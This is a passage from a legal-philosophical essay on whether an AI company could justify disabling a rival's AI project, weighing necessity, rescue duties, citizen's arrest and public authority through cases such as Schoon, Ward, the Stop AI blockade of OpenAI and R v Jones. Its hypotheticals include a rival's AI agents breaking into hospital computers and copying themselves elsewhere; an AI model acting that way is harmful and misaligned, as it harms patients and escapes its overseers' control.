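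Courts are particularly strict about alternatives. In the English case *Southwark v Williams* (1971), homeless families moved into empty houses owned by a London council and pleaded necessity when the council sued to get the houses back. The court ruled against the families, though their need was real. Lord Denning, one of the judges, feared that necessity would otherwise "open a door which no man could shut". London had many homeless people and many empty houses, so a right to break in would have let homeless people decide for themselves how those houses were used.

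The all-rivals case has the same problem. The company fears a condition that may last for years, and its remedy would be a policy for the whole industry. The ongoing-attack case is more like the fire, because it concerns one event that will be over soon. The question of which lawful alternatives a company has in 2026 belongs under the argument that only public authority may act.

There must also be a direct causal link between breaking the law and avoiding the harm. The ropes held the ship, and removing the house left the fire nothing to burn. In the ongoing-attack case, disabling the rival's servers stops the agents unless they have copied themselves elsewhere. In the planned-run case the link is weaker, because the rival or another developer may still build an unstoppable system later.

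Even a defendant who meets all these conditions will fail if the legislature has already decided the question against him. The defendant in the leading American case was an organization, the Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative. After California's voters legalized marijuana in 1996 for patients whose doctors recommended it, the cooperative began supplying it to them, though federal law still prohibited this. The federal government obtained an injunction, but the cooperative kept supplying its members and argued that some had no other effective treatment. A federal appeals court accepted that medical necessity could be a defense.

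The Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001). Congress had classified marijuana as a drug with no accepted medical use and exempted only government-approved research. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Court that Congress had already weighed the harms and that a court could not weigh them again. He called it an open question whether federal courts could ever recognize a necessity defense that Congress had not enacted. Three justices agreed with the result but would have left the defense open for a seriously ill patient who had no alternative.

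Of these defendants, the cooperative is most like the acting company, since it was an organization claiming necessity on behalf of other people. The Court rejected its plea because of what Congress had decided about marijuana, not because it was an organization. A company that disabled a rival's computers would probably face federal as well as state charges, so Thomas's doubt about the whole defense could matter a good deal.

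For AI, much would depend on what counts as a legislative decision. A statute that licensed large training runs would defeat the company's plea if the rival had met the licensing conditions. If no statute addressed such runs, the company could argue that the legislature had not decided the question. A failed bill would be weak evidence either way, because legislators vote against bills for many reasons.

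### Protesters who pleaded necessity

The most relevant trials so far are of protesters, who often plead necessity partly so that a jury will hear about a war or climate change.

In December 1989 about thirty people went into an Internal Revenue Service office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood on the counters and walls, and chanted against American spending in El Salvador. Gregory Schoon and two others stood trial for obstructing the tax office's work and disobeying a federal officer's order to leave. They testified about conditions in El Salvador, but the trial court refused to allow a necessity defense and convicted them.

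In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the convictions on a broader ground than it needed. It held that necessity is never a defense to indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law, or interfering with a policy, that is not the object of the protest. Schoon, for example, did not object to the rule against obstructing tax offices. Direct civil disobedience means breaking the law one objects to, or preventing its execution in a specific instance where a particular harm would otherwise follow.

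The court reasoned that a jury may not treat a lawful government policy as a harm to weigh against a protester's crime. It also reasoned that the protesters' use of fake blood in Tucson could not end a war unless Congress then decided to act. Because Congress could act, the protesters always had the lawful alternative of petitioning it, even if they were unlikely to persuade it.

The judges contrasted this with traditional necessity cases, such as destroying property to stop a fire from spreading or stealing food from a cabin when lost in the woods. In those cases the act itself ends the danger. Disabling a training run is similar, because it works whether or not the company persuades anybody. The court's reasoning about lawful policies also applies less clearly to a private developer's project than to a war that Congress pays for. So *Schoon* does not rule out the acting company's defense,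 although a judge could still reject it under the other requirements.

Washington's state courts have been more willing to let juries decide. In 2016 Ken Ward, one of the Valve Turners, cut his way into a site in Skagit County and closed a valve on the Trans Mountain pipeline, which brings Canadian oil to refineries in the state. Prosecutors tried him for burglary and sabotage, and the judge would not let him plead necessity. The first jury could not agree, and a second convicted him of burglary but deadlocked on sabotage.

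In *State v. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed Ward's conviction because the trial judge had violated his constitutional right to present a defense. Ward had worked on environmental problems for more than forty years and offered evidence that most of his efforts had failed. The court thought this was enough for a jury to consider whether he had any reasonable legal alternative.

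George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, stood on a railway line in Spokane in 2016 to protest against trains carrying coal and oil. Prosecutors charged him with trespassing and obstructing a train. The trial judge agreed to let him plead necessity, but before the trial the county prosecutor persuaded two higher courts to forbid it. In *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021), the Washington Supreme Court sided with Taylor. It held that a lawful method might not be a reasonable alternative if the defendant has tried it repeatedly without success, and that Taylor had enough evidence of this to put the question to a jury.

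Both rulings concerned who should decide whether the defendant was justified, and neither established that the defendant was. They would still help the acting company, which could cite them to argue that a jury should hear about its failed appeals to regulators. But the company would first need to have appealed and failed, and 30 days is a short time to do that. A firm racing to build the same technology is also unlikely to have a record like Ward's forty years of campaigning.

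The defense rarely succeeds outright. In 2018 Mary Ann Driscoll, a judge in Boston, accepted a necessity plea from thirteen people who had obstructed construction of a gas pipeline in West Roxbury. Prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions, so there was no jury and no one faced jail.

A San Francisco jury heard a plea of this kind in 2026. On April 15, 2024, protesters against Israel's war in Gaza stopped their cars on the Golden Gate Bridge and locked themselves together, blocking southbound traffic for about four hours. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported that seven of them stood trial for felony conspiracy and several misdemeanors, including nine counts of falsely imprisoning people stuck on the bridge.

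Two of the defendants, Conrad De Jesus and Sara Cantor, testified that they had believed necessity justified the blockade. De Jesus had already written to his congressional representative, marched in rallies and urged Oakland's city council to call for a ceasefire. Another defendant testified that "there were no avenues left", according to Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters*.

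Cantor thought the protest had achieved its immediate goal, because the Biden administration briefly paused some weapons deliveries. Even if the protest did influence the pause, it worked only because officials chose to respond, which is the kind of causal link the court rejected in *Schoon*. The blockade also created dangers. Prosecutors said it left people without food, water or bathrooms and put them at risk in a medical emergency.

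On July 2, 2026, the jury found all seven guilty of several misdemeanors but could not agree on the conspiracy charge or on misdemeanor trespass, as David reported in *Golden Gate Bridge pro-Palestine protesters convicted on most charges, but felonies fail* (2026). A defense lawyer quoted in CBS News' *Pro-Palestinian protesters who blocked Golden Gate Bridge convicted of misdemeanor charges* attributed the deadlock on conspiracy to weak evidence. The necessity argument probably does not explain that deadlock, because jurors who thought the blockade necessary should have refused to convict on the misdemeanors too.

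The judge sentenced each defendant to 30 days in jail and six months' probation. KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026) notes that they may serve half the time in a work program. Prosecutors dropped the conspiracy charge instead of seeking a second trial. KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters receive their sentence* reports that the defendants plan to appeal and that the judge put any jail time on hold until they file.

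### The blockade of OpenAI

A few weeks before the bridge verdict, another San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn for trying to stop an AI company. Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years, belongs to Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development.

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, when OpenAI's offices were closed, members of the group locked a steel chain through the front door handles of its headquarters and sat down outside. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, quoted one of them, Guido Reichstadter, claiming a "right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action to stop an imminent threat".

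The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecution's account. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, and the police cited them. The chain was soon off the door.

Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the group, faced charges over the protests at OpenAI. They readily admitted obstructing the company's business and said they were going to trial to raise awareness. Kaufmyn told reporters that she and the others saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and she asked people to imagine what they would do if they believed the same.

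Some activists want a trial for its own sake. Sullivan, in *Desperate Times and Desperate Measures*, asks whether the risk of prison has become a useful tool for animal activists who practise "open rescue", taking animals from farms without hiding their own identities. Stop AI hoped its trial would be the first in which ordinary jurors considered whether AI might cause human extinction.

The defense wanted those jurors to hear from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In November 2025 a member of the defense team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. His lawyers asked the court to throw it out, and the judge then handling the case left the decision to the trial judge. The subpoena was no longer in effect by the end of December.

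When Kaufmyn's trial began, her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity but did not yet know whether the judge would allow it. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that Kaufmyn hoped to issue a new subpoena if the judge allowed the defense. She expected the trial to last about ten days with it and less without it. She explained the blockade by citing Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us".

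If Altman had testified that his company's work might kill everyone, jurors might have found it easier to accept that a reasonable person would fear this. His testimony would have done little to show that chaining a door was necessary.

The defense called Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about uncontrolled AI development. The jury still convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026 on all four misdemeanor counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot.

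According to Mishaan, Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first of these counts because of concerns about the First Amendment, which protects free speech and assembly. That ruling does not support the necessity argument, and a company that disabled a rival's servers could hardly call that speech.

The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day counted as two. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She reported to jail on August 14. She told supporters that the verdict surprised her after Russell's testimony.

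The published accounts do not make clear whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports Kaufmyn, said that the jury "rejected" the defense, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*, which suggests that jurors had the chance to consider it. Russell's appearance suggests the same, since his expertise has no obvious bearing on who chained a door. But Krueger may have been speaking loosely, and a judge can hear evidence for a defense and still decide that it is too weak to put to the jury. The District Attorney's announcement does not mention necessity.

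If Begert withheld the instruction, the jurors never had to decide whether the danger from AI could justify the blockade. If he gave it, they rejected the defense, but jurors don't give reasons for a guilty verdict. They may have doubted that there was an emergency, or thought that Kaufmyn had lawful alternatives. They may also have believed everything Russell told them but doubted that chaining the door of a closed office would prevent human extinction.

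### From a locked door to a disabled project

Kaufmyn's conviction does not bind any other court, and the acting company would not necessarily lose because she did. Her blockade was weak on causation. Disabling a rival's project would be much more effective, since the project could not continue until the rival repaired it. A juror who convicted Kaufmyn because the chain was useless could consistently acquit the company.

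But the company's act would be more harmful for the same reason it would be more effective. The chain obstructed an empty building for part of a Saturday. Disabling a major AI project could destroy equipment worth billions of dollars and cut off customers who had nothing to do with the danger. The company would therefore need much better evidence that it had prevented something worse. It would probably also face felony charges, and the people who carried out the plan could face far more than 14 days in jail.

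The company would have better access to evidence than Kaufmyn. Its engineers could explain how such systems fail, and it might have test results from its own models. But jurors would notice that these witnesses worked for a competitor. Russell had no rival product to protect, and Kaufmyn gained only publicity for her cause from the blockade, which left her with a criminal record. The necessity defense doesn't require a pure motive, but a financial one would make it harder to convince a jury that the company honestly believed it had no choice.

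The protesters also acted in public and waited for the police. The necessity defense doesn't require this, but it let other people judge what they had done and undo it quickly. A company that announced its plan to disable a rival's project would give the rival time to prevent it, but if it acted secretly, nobody could correct a mistake until the damage was done. The danger would also be harder to show than in the San Francisco case, where the men who blew up the house could point to the fire.

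Compared with the protesters' case, the company's would probably be weakest on the question of alternatives. De Jesus and Ward could say that they were private citizens whom the authorities had ignored for years. A leading AI developer has lawyers, money and the attention of officials, and it may know the rival's executives personally. In the planned-run case, it would have to explain why none of these advantages had helped in 30 days. In the ongoing-attack case, they might help its defense, because it could show that it had called the rival and the hospital within minutes. If the rival answered and could shut the agents down itself, the company would have no necessity defense for doing it first.

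## The arguments from a duty to rescue and from citizen's arrest

Necessity and defense of others would at most permit a company to halt a rival's project. One could go further and argue that the company has a duty to halt it. If only one company can save eight billion people, it seems odd to say that saving them is optional. A court that convicted the company would then be punishing it for doing its duty.

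### What the law asks of a bystander

American law mostly rejects the first step of this argument. Under section 314 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, knowing that someone needs your help does not by itself give you a legal duty to provide it. A federal appeals court applied this rule when a plaintiff named Turbe sued the Virgin Islands' water and power authority over broken street lights. The court held that merely failing to provide protective services does not ordinarily make anyone liable.

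Section 315 is closer to the company's situation because it concerns dangerous third parties. Under the rule, which appears in the Kansas case *Estate of Beckner v Jensen*, nobody has to control another person's conduct to stop him from injuring someone, unless there is a special relationship such as that between parent and child or employer and employee. Competitors have no such relationship. A company that watched a rival's agents break into a hospital's computers and did nothing would ordinarily owe the patients no compensation.

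Courts have made exceptions, but they expect only easy help. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a man ran from a California saloon, where someone was threatening a customer, to a bar across the road. He asked the bartender to call the police or let him do it. The bartender refused, and the gunman killed the customer. A California appeals court let the dead man's child sue the bar's owner. The bartender only had to make a phone call or let the man use the phone.

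Vermont has gone further by statute. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Emergency medical care*, a person who knows that someone faces grave physical harm must give reasonable assistance, unless others are already helping. He need not endanger himself or neglect important duties to others. The maximum fine is $100, according to FindLaw's *Vermont Statutes Title 12. Court Procedure, § 519. Emergency medical care*.

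The Vermont statute also protects a person who gives the required help from civil damages, unless he is grossly negligent or expects payment. A company that ruined a rival's servers might try to use this protection against the rival's claim for damages. That would stretch a section on emergency medical care, and the protection would not cover criminal charges.

Germany's penalties are heavier, but the help that section 323c of its Criminal Code requires is often just as easy to give. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* describes a case in which a local court fined defendants 2,400 to 3,600 euros for walking past an old man who had collapsed in a bank.

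Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code is more promising for the company because its first paragraph is about preventing crimes. It covers anyone who deliberately fails to prevent a serious crime, or an offence against someone's bodily integrity, when he could do so by acting immediately and without risk to himself or third parties. The second paragraph covers a failure to help a person in peril. Either failure can bring five years in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros.

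This duty may override another criminal prohibition. A French doctor who reveals a patient's secrets commits an offence, but the Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins, the doctors' professional body, lists article 223-6 among the provisions that can let a doctor break confidentiality when there is a risk of terrorism. Article 122-4 of the same code also protects a person who does what a statute orders, so the company could argue that it should not be convicted for intervening because article 223-6 orders it to do so.

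That is probably the best legal version of the argument from rescue, but it assumes that article 223-6 requires people to damage property. Under the article's second paragraph, a rescuer can help by acting personally or by summoning someone else. Courts expect a rescuer to do both if necessary, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Nothing in that paragraph or the government's answer requires a rescuer to commit a crime against a third party.

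France has a separate rule on lawful defense, article 122-5, which sets its own conditions for using force against an attacker. A member of the Assemblée nationale asked the government to presume lawful defense when someone goes to the aid of an assault victim, so that people would not be afraid to intervene. If the duty to help already authorized force, a rescuer would not need that presumption.

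The danger must also be close. Service-Public's *What is non-assistance to a person in danger?*, a French government guide, describes the victim as in serious and imminent danger. The planned run may be too far off to meet this requirement, as it may be for necessity.

The Vermont and German statutes exempt a person who could help only by breaching other important duties, presumably including the duty not to destroy other people's property. Destroying property breaches that duty unless necessity permits it, so a rescue statute could require the company to do so only where necessity already permits it. The company therefore has to establish necessity first, and the duty to rescue does not help it do so.

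### The duty of whoever caused the danger

The law is much stricter with someone who caused the danger. Under article 128 of the *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (droit-bilingue.ch), a person who fails to help someone he has injured faces up to three years in prison if he could reasonably have been expected to help. Section 321 of the Restatement (Second) requires anyone who realizes that his own act has created an unreasonable risk of injury to take reasonable care to stop that risk from taking effect. *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties*, a 2011 article, notes that the Restatement (Third) replaces this part of the Second. The newer text keeps the duty, even for people whose original conduct was blameless.

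In the ongoing-attack case, this duty falls most clearly on the rival, which must try to shut its agents down. But it might also apply to the acting company, which may have published the methods the rival used or pushed the rival to hurry.

*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), one of the cases in Open Casebook's *Duty I*, shows how a company can be liable for starting a race. A Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to follow him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control the teenagers, but the Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against it because the station itself had created the risk.

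An AI developer that set off a reckless race might be in a similar position. But the station's duty was to run a safer contest or call it off, and it had neither a duty nor a right to ram the teenagers' cars. For a developer, reasonable care would more naturally mean slowing its own work, sharing what it knows about safety and warning people. Having set off the race would also count against the developer's necessity defense in California.

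### The drowning child

Perhaps the law is too lenient with people who do nothing. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He clearly ought to wade in, even though it would muddy his clothes. His general principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. He used it to argue that people in rich countries should give far more to the refugees from East Bengal, who numbered at least nine million.

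The Australian philosopher Peter Singer held that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference. On his view, the company could not excuse itself by pointing out that the victims were strangers or that other AI developers had also stood by.

Singer's rescuer spoils his own clothes, whereas the company would be destroying someone else's machines. Singer includes "doing something that is wrong in itself" among the sacrifices that can cancel the duty. So his principle does not require the company to disable the project until someone has shown that doing so would not be wrong in itself, or that the wrong would be far less serious than the danger.

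Singer wrote that preventing millions of people from starving was at least as pressing as upholding property norms. But he was objecting to the habit of condemning thieves while excusing people who spend money on luxuries, and he asked his readers to give away their own money.

His principle is demanding even when the company applies it only to its own property. A leading developer that believed the race might kill everyone could stop its own dangerous runs, publish its safety research or lend engineers to a hospital under attack. It would lose money and perhaps its lead, but it would not wrong anyone.

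Singer also noticed a problem with having many rescuers. If they all give at once, without knowing what the others are giving, the refugees may receive more than they can use, and some of the sacrifice is wasted. With AI projects the result could be much worse. Three developers might each feel obliged to disable the most dangerous project, disagree about which one that was, and disable one another's.

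### The runaway trolley

Helen Frowe's argument suits the company better because it concerns rescues that harm a third party. *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (Frowe 2018) discusses a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Many philosophers think the bystander may divert the trolley but does not have to, whereas Frowe thinks he ordinarily has to.

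A lesser-evil justification is a permission to cause harm to prevent a much greater harm. Frowe regards such cases as rescues when the harm is done to protect others. She argues that we ordinarily have a duty to rescue people unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from us or violate someone else's rights. If neither exception applies, we must rescue them even if this harms an innocent person. And if someone can have a duty to kill one person to save five, it seems easy to establish a duty to break machines to save billions.

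Lillehammer, in *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023), and Kerah Gordon-Solmon, in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (2023), disagree with Frowe. They defend the more common view that the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to. One reply to Frowe is that the reasons for saving people and the reasons against killing someone are too different to weigh precisely. Someone who can't decide between a flat in the city and a house by the sea may still be undecided if the house becomes slightly cheaper. Similarly, the bystander may still have a choice if the trolley threatens six people instead of five.

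But anyone who gives this reply can accept that acting is no longer optional when enough lives are at stake. Eight billion lives are surely enough to require breaking some machinery, if the danger is certain and breaking the machinery will end it. The company therefore has little need to settle the dispute about the trolley.

Relying on a forecast is a much bigger problem. The bystander can see the trolley and the five people, and he knows that the switch works. Suppose instead that no trolley has appeared, but the owner of a workshop thinks there is a 10% chance that one will come down the line next month and kill everyone in town. The only way he can think of to stop it is to wreck a competitor's workshop. The competitor thinks the chance is one in a million.

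The owner may be right, and a 10% chance of such a disaster would be a good reason to do something. But it is far from clear that he is permitted to wreck the workshop, and Frowe's argument applies only if he is. Frowe argues from a permission to cause harm to a duty to cause it. This gives no reason to accept the permission to someone who doubts it because the estimate is private, or because the competitor's loss is certain and the danger is not.

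If Frowe is right, there is even a reason to grant fewer permissions. A rule that let developers disable any project whose risk they put at 10% would usually oblige them to disable it. A cautious company that chose to write to a regulator instead would be failing in its duty. Its engineers could not excuse themselves by citing the risk of prison, because the rule would have removed that risk. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has reason to doubt either Frowe's thesis or the rule. The rule seems more doubtful, since her thesis is most plausible when the facts are clear.

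### A bar of chocolate

Citizen's arrest looks like a more practical basis for the company's act, since it already lets private people use force against offenders when police are absent. But the power is narrow, and someone acting in good faith can easily exceed it.

In October 1990 a store detective at a Woolworths in Kingston, south-west London, saw Graham Self, a police detective with 17 years' service, pick up a 79p bar of chocolate and leave without paying. A shop assistant and a passing motorist chased Self, and he kicked them both. The motorist told Self he was under citizen's arrest. Self later said he had forgotten about the chocolate and then panicked. The jury acquitted him of theft but convicted him of assaulting the two men with intent to resist a lawful arrest.

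In *R. v Self* (1992), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales quashed both convictions. The jury had acquitted Self of theft, so there had been no offence and neither man had the power to arrest him, even though Self himself thought the men had acted very properly.

The wording that decided the case survives in section 24A of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, which now governs private arrests in England and Wales. It covers indictable offences, meaning those serious enough for trial in the Crown Court. While such an offence is going on, a private person may arrest anyone he reasonably suspects of committing it. Once the offence is over, he may arrest on reasonable suspicion only if somebody did commit it. A reasonable mistake about who committed the offence therefore doesn't make the arrest unlawful, but a mistake about whether there was an offence does.

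The person making the arrest must also have reasonable grounds to think it necessary, for example to prevent an injury, damage to property or an escape. It must appear to them that a police constable could not reasonably make the arrest instead. Section 24A of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* does not let private people arrest someone who is about to commit an offence, though section 24 lets a constable do so.

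California similarly lets a private person arrest someone for an offense committed or attempted in his presence, under section 837 of its Penal Code (animallaw.info, *West's Annotated California Codes. Penal Code*). For a felony committed elsewhere, he may arrest a person he has reasonable cause to believe did it, but only if someone actually committed the felony. New York's rule is stricter. The New York State Senate's *Arrest without a warrant; by any person; when and where authorized* allows an arrest only if the suspect has "in fact committed" the offense, so even a reasonable mistake about who did it makes the arrest unauthorized.

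Someone who makes an arrest without authority can be sued for false imprisonment. The judges in *Self* relied partly on a 1914 English false imprisonment case against a company, the bookseller W H Smith. California's section 847 protects police officers from such suits in several situations, but its immunity clause does not mention the private person who made the arrest.

A citizen's arrest is also supposed to be brief. A Cal State LA police order quotes the California code, which defines an arrest as taking a person into custody. The citizen must then deliver that person to a magistrate or peace officer without unnecessary delay. A New York court opinion on FindLaw describes a similar duty. The Cal State LA order adds that officers may refuse an arrest they reasonably believe to be unlawful, so a public official checks the citizen's judgment almost at once.

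### Georgia repeals its law

In February 2020 three white men chased Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man jogging near Brunswick, Georgia, and one of them shot him dead. They said they had suspected him of a crime. WNYC's *In Ahmaud Arbery's Name, Georgia Repeals Citizen's Arrest Law* reported that the defense was relying on the state's Civil War-era citizen's arrest statute.

Governor Brian Kemp signed the repeal on May 10, 2021, after the Georgia House had supported the bill unanimously. He said the state had to make sure nobody could use the old statute to justify "rogue vigilantism" (Office of the Governor of Georgia, *Gov. Kemp Signs Citizen's Arrest Overhaul*, 2021). Bystanders can no longer make an arrest even for a crime committed in their presence, according to Amy's *Georgia Gov. Kemp signs repeal of 1863 citizen's arrest law*. The new law also limits deadly force, according to The Hill's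 *Kemp signs bill repealing citizen's arrest law after Ahmaud Arbery shooting*. A jury convicted all three men of murder that November.

Kemp objected that the old statute was "ripe for abuse", and a power to act on suspicion against a competitor would be too. This holds even though breaking machines is far less serious than killing a man, and the company might have much better evidence than Arbery's pursuers had.

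Opinion in England is moving partly the other way. *The perils of a citizen's arrest* (Parpworth, 2024) was written after the policing minister, Chris Philp, reportedly suggested that more citizen's arrests might help with shoplifting. Parpworth advises caution under the present law but would reform it to better protect citizens, security guards and store detectives. Better protection for people who stop shoplifters would still not help someone who wants to prevent an offence next month.

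### The three cases

In the ongoing-attack case, the company can at least point to an attack that is happening now. Breaking into hospital computers is a crime when a person does it, but nobody can take a software agent into custody or deliver it to a magistrate. The rival's engineers may have committed no offense, depending on how the law treats building and running such a system. Arresting them could also be disastrous, because they may be the people best able to shut the agents down.

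If one employee released the agents deliberately, and the company's staff found him when no police officer could get there in time, English law might let them hold him. They could use reasonable force to do so, but disabling the rival's servers would not help them hold him, so they would need another defense for disabling the servers.

A duty to rescue is more useful in this case, but it requires milder action than the company had in mind. In Germany or France, an engineer at the company who realized that patients were in danger might have to warn the hospital and call the police. If she knew how to stop the agents, she might also have to tell the rival. The rival has the stronger duty because its own system caused the danger, and it could meet part of that duty by asking the company for help. If the rival let the company shut down the rival's own servers, the company would not need a defense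 for damaging them. If the rival refused or did not answer, the company would again have to rely on necessity.

In the planned-run case, there is nobody to arrest even if the run itself would be a crime, because buying chips and setting a date are normally only preparation. The rescue statutes also fit the case poorly. Germany has a separate rule for future crimes, section 138 of its Criminal Code. Anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder, or of a plan to commit one of several other serious crimes, must tell the authorities or the intended victim in time. A risky training run is not one of the listed crimes, but the company could still voluntarily give its evidence to the authorities and the public. Singer's principle would require it to do so unless publishing the evidence created a comparable danger, for example by helping others build the same system.

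Citizen's arrest doesn't justify the company's plan in the all-rivals case. Some of the rivals may never do anything dangerous, let alone criminal, and the company intends to keep their projects disabled indefinitely. A citizen who makes an arrest has to hand over the suspect as soon as an officer can take over, but the company's plan works only if it keeps control. Frowe's argument could make the plan a duty only if the company already had a justification for disabling every project, including the harmless ones.

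## The argument that only public authority may act

The woman at the station held the man down because no police officer was there to do it. If an officer had been standing beside her, she should have let the officer restrain him. Opponents of private force can argue that every defense discussed so far has the same limit, permitting private force only for the short time before officials can take over.

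When a danger lasts for months, there is usually time to take it to a public authority. Suppose an engineer lives below a private dam and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will burst next winter. He may be the best-qualified person in the valley, but few people would let him drain the reservoir one night. He can take his calculations to the dam inspectors, who can hear the owner's answer, get a second opinion, consider the farms that need the water, and hold this dam to the same standard as others. If they decide badly, courts and voters can hold them to account. The engineer can't provide these safeguards, even if his calculations are right. A company that halts another's AI project is in the same position, and it also competes with the project it stops.

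### Officials for the time being

Malcolm Thorburn's *Justifications, Powers, and Authority* (2008) gives this view a basis in criminal law. Most theorists of justification ask whether the defendant did the right thing. Thorburn thinks they should first ask whether the defendant had the power to decide.

A police search of a house without a warrant is generally unjustified, even if a judge would have granted one. Similarly, a prison officer who punishes someone before the court has sentenced them is a vigilante, even if the court later chooses the same punishment. On this theory, a company could be right that a planned run is dangerous and still have no justification for stopping it.

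Thorburn places private citizens at the bottom of the official hierarchy. A police officer must leave a decision to a judge when there is time to ask one, and a citizen must leave it to the police officer. When nobody more senior is available and the decision can't wait, the citizen temporarily becomes a public official. In support, Thorburn cites a Canadian court, which traced the citizen's power of arrest to the duty of Henry II's subjects to keep the king's peace, and William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who held that killing is justified only when it serves one of the state's purposes, such as preventing a murder.

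The theory explains why courts rule against defendants who had time to ask for help. Thorburn cites an Indiana boy who took a handgun to school because he feared a gang he had left. The court denied him a necessity defense because he could have told his parents or the police, or asked to stay at home. He was a child, and he had much more reason to fear for his own life than the acting company has in the planned-run case.

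The theory would help the company in one respect. If the company really had the power to decide, a court should ask only whether it decided reasonably on the facts it had at the time. But a company standing in for an official would also be bound by the limits on real officials, who may not use their powers for private gain. A dam inspector who owned the reservoir next door would have to leave the decision to a colleague. The company has a similar conflict of interest, because it would gain months on a competitor, but it has no colleague who could decide instead.

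The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner, whose own account of justification Thorburn had criticized, replied that the theory is too broad. In *Justification under Authority*, Gardner (2010) agrees that courts sometimes defer to a decision made by someone on the spot, as with arrest, but argues that self-defense is a counterexample. This is plausible, since a man who is being strangled doesn't seem to need the state's authority to push his attacker away, and could do so on an island with no state. The California court that excused John Geary for blowing up a house in 1849 also relied on a right that people have without any government.

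If some rights of defense do not come from the state, the company might have one too. But even a right that does not come from the state can give way when a state is there to act. Thorburn limits his claim to what Anglo-American criminal law recognizes and leaves open what private citizens may do morally. His theory therefore makes an acquittal less likely, but it does not prove that the company would act wrongly.

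### The airbase at Fairford

English judges had to consider whether private individuals may use force against a public danger after protesters tried to obstruct the invasion of Iraq. On the night of March 13, 2003, a week before the war began, Margaret Jones and Paul Milling broke into RAF Fairford, an airbase in Gloucestershire, and damaged fuel tankers and bomb trailers. Five days later, police caught Toby Olditch and Philip Pritchard with equipment for disabling American bombers at the base. Prosecutors accused a fifth protester, Josh Richards, of trying to set fire to a bomber.

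The five wanted to rely on section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967, which permits reasonable force to prevent crime. They meant the crime of aggression, the waging of an unlawful war, for which the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders after 1945. The House of Lords heard their appeal together with those of fifteen other protesters in *R v. Jones* (2006).

The judges, who sat in what was then the United Kingdom's highest court, accepted that aggression is a crime in international law and that its core elements have been clear since 1945. They still dismissed the appeals, because "crime" in section 3 means a crime under domestic law. Only Parliament can create new crimes, and in 2001 it gave English courts power to try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but not aggression. A court that treated aggression as a domestic crime would also have to judge whether its own government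 had committed it.

The second reason matters less for AI, because a rival developer does not conduct foreign policy, but the first is a serious obstacle. An English court could not treat a planned training run as a crime merely because it was reckless, or because foreign governments had agreed to condemn such runs. Parliament would have to make it a crime. The company's sincere belief that the run was criminal would not help either, because a defendant's mistaken belief counts only if it is about the facts.

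The protesters' demands for documents gave the judges another reason for caution. Some had asked the government for its military plans, including maps of the sites it meant to bomb. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, thought that if courts granted such requests, prosecutors would probably have to drop these cases. A company on trial for disabling a rival's project would have a similar reason to demand the rival's test results and technical plans, and if the court agreed, the company could gain access to the rival's secrets by attacking its project.

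### The only lawman in town

Lord Hoffmann, another of the judges, was willing to assume that aggression was a domestic crime, that the protesters honestly expected it, and that damaging property counts as force. But section 3 permits only reasonable force, and he thought no force was reasonable here.

The central question, he said, was whether a court should judge the protesters as if each were "the sheriff in a Western, the only law man in town". Jones and Milling had described themselves much as a resistance fighter in occupied France might have, but they lived in a democracy with police, courts and elections, and a court had to judge their conduct in that setting. Citing Hobbes and Max Weber, he explained that states tightly control the use of force because society would otherwise slide into anarchy.

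Hoffmann accepted that a citizen may use force in an emergency, when a serious crime is imminent and there is no practical way to call for help. But if officials could do what is needed, he thought the citizen must leave it to them. Geary had no fire brigade to call in San Francisco. Hoffmann, though, quoted an earlier judge, Lord Upjohn, who thought that a man could no longer safely pull down his neighbour's house to stop a fire, because a court would tell him that he should have called the fire brigade.

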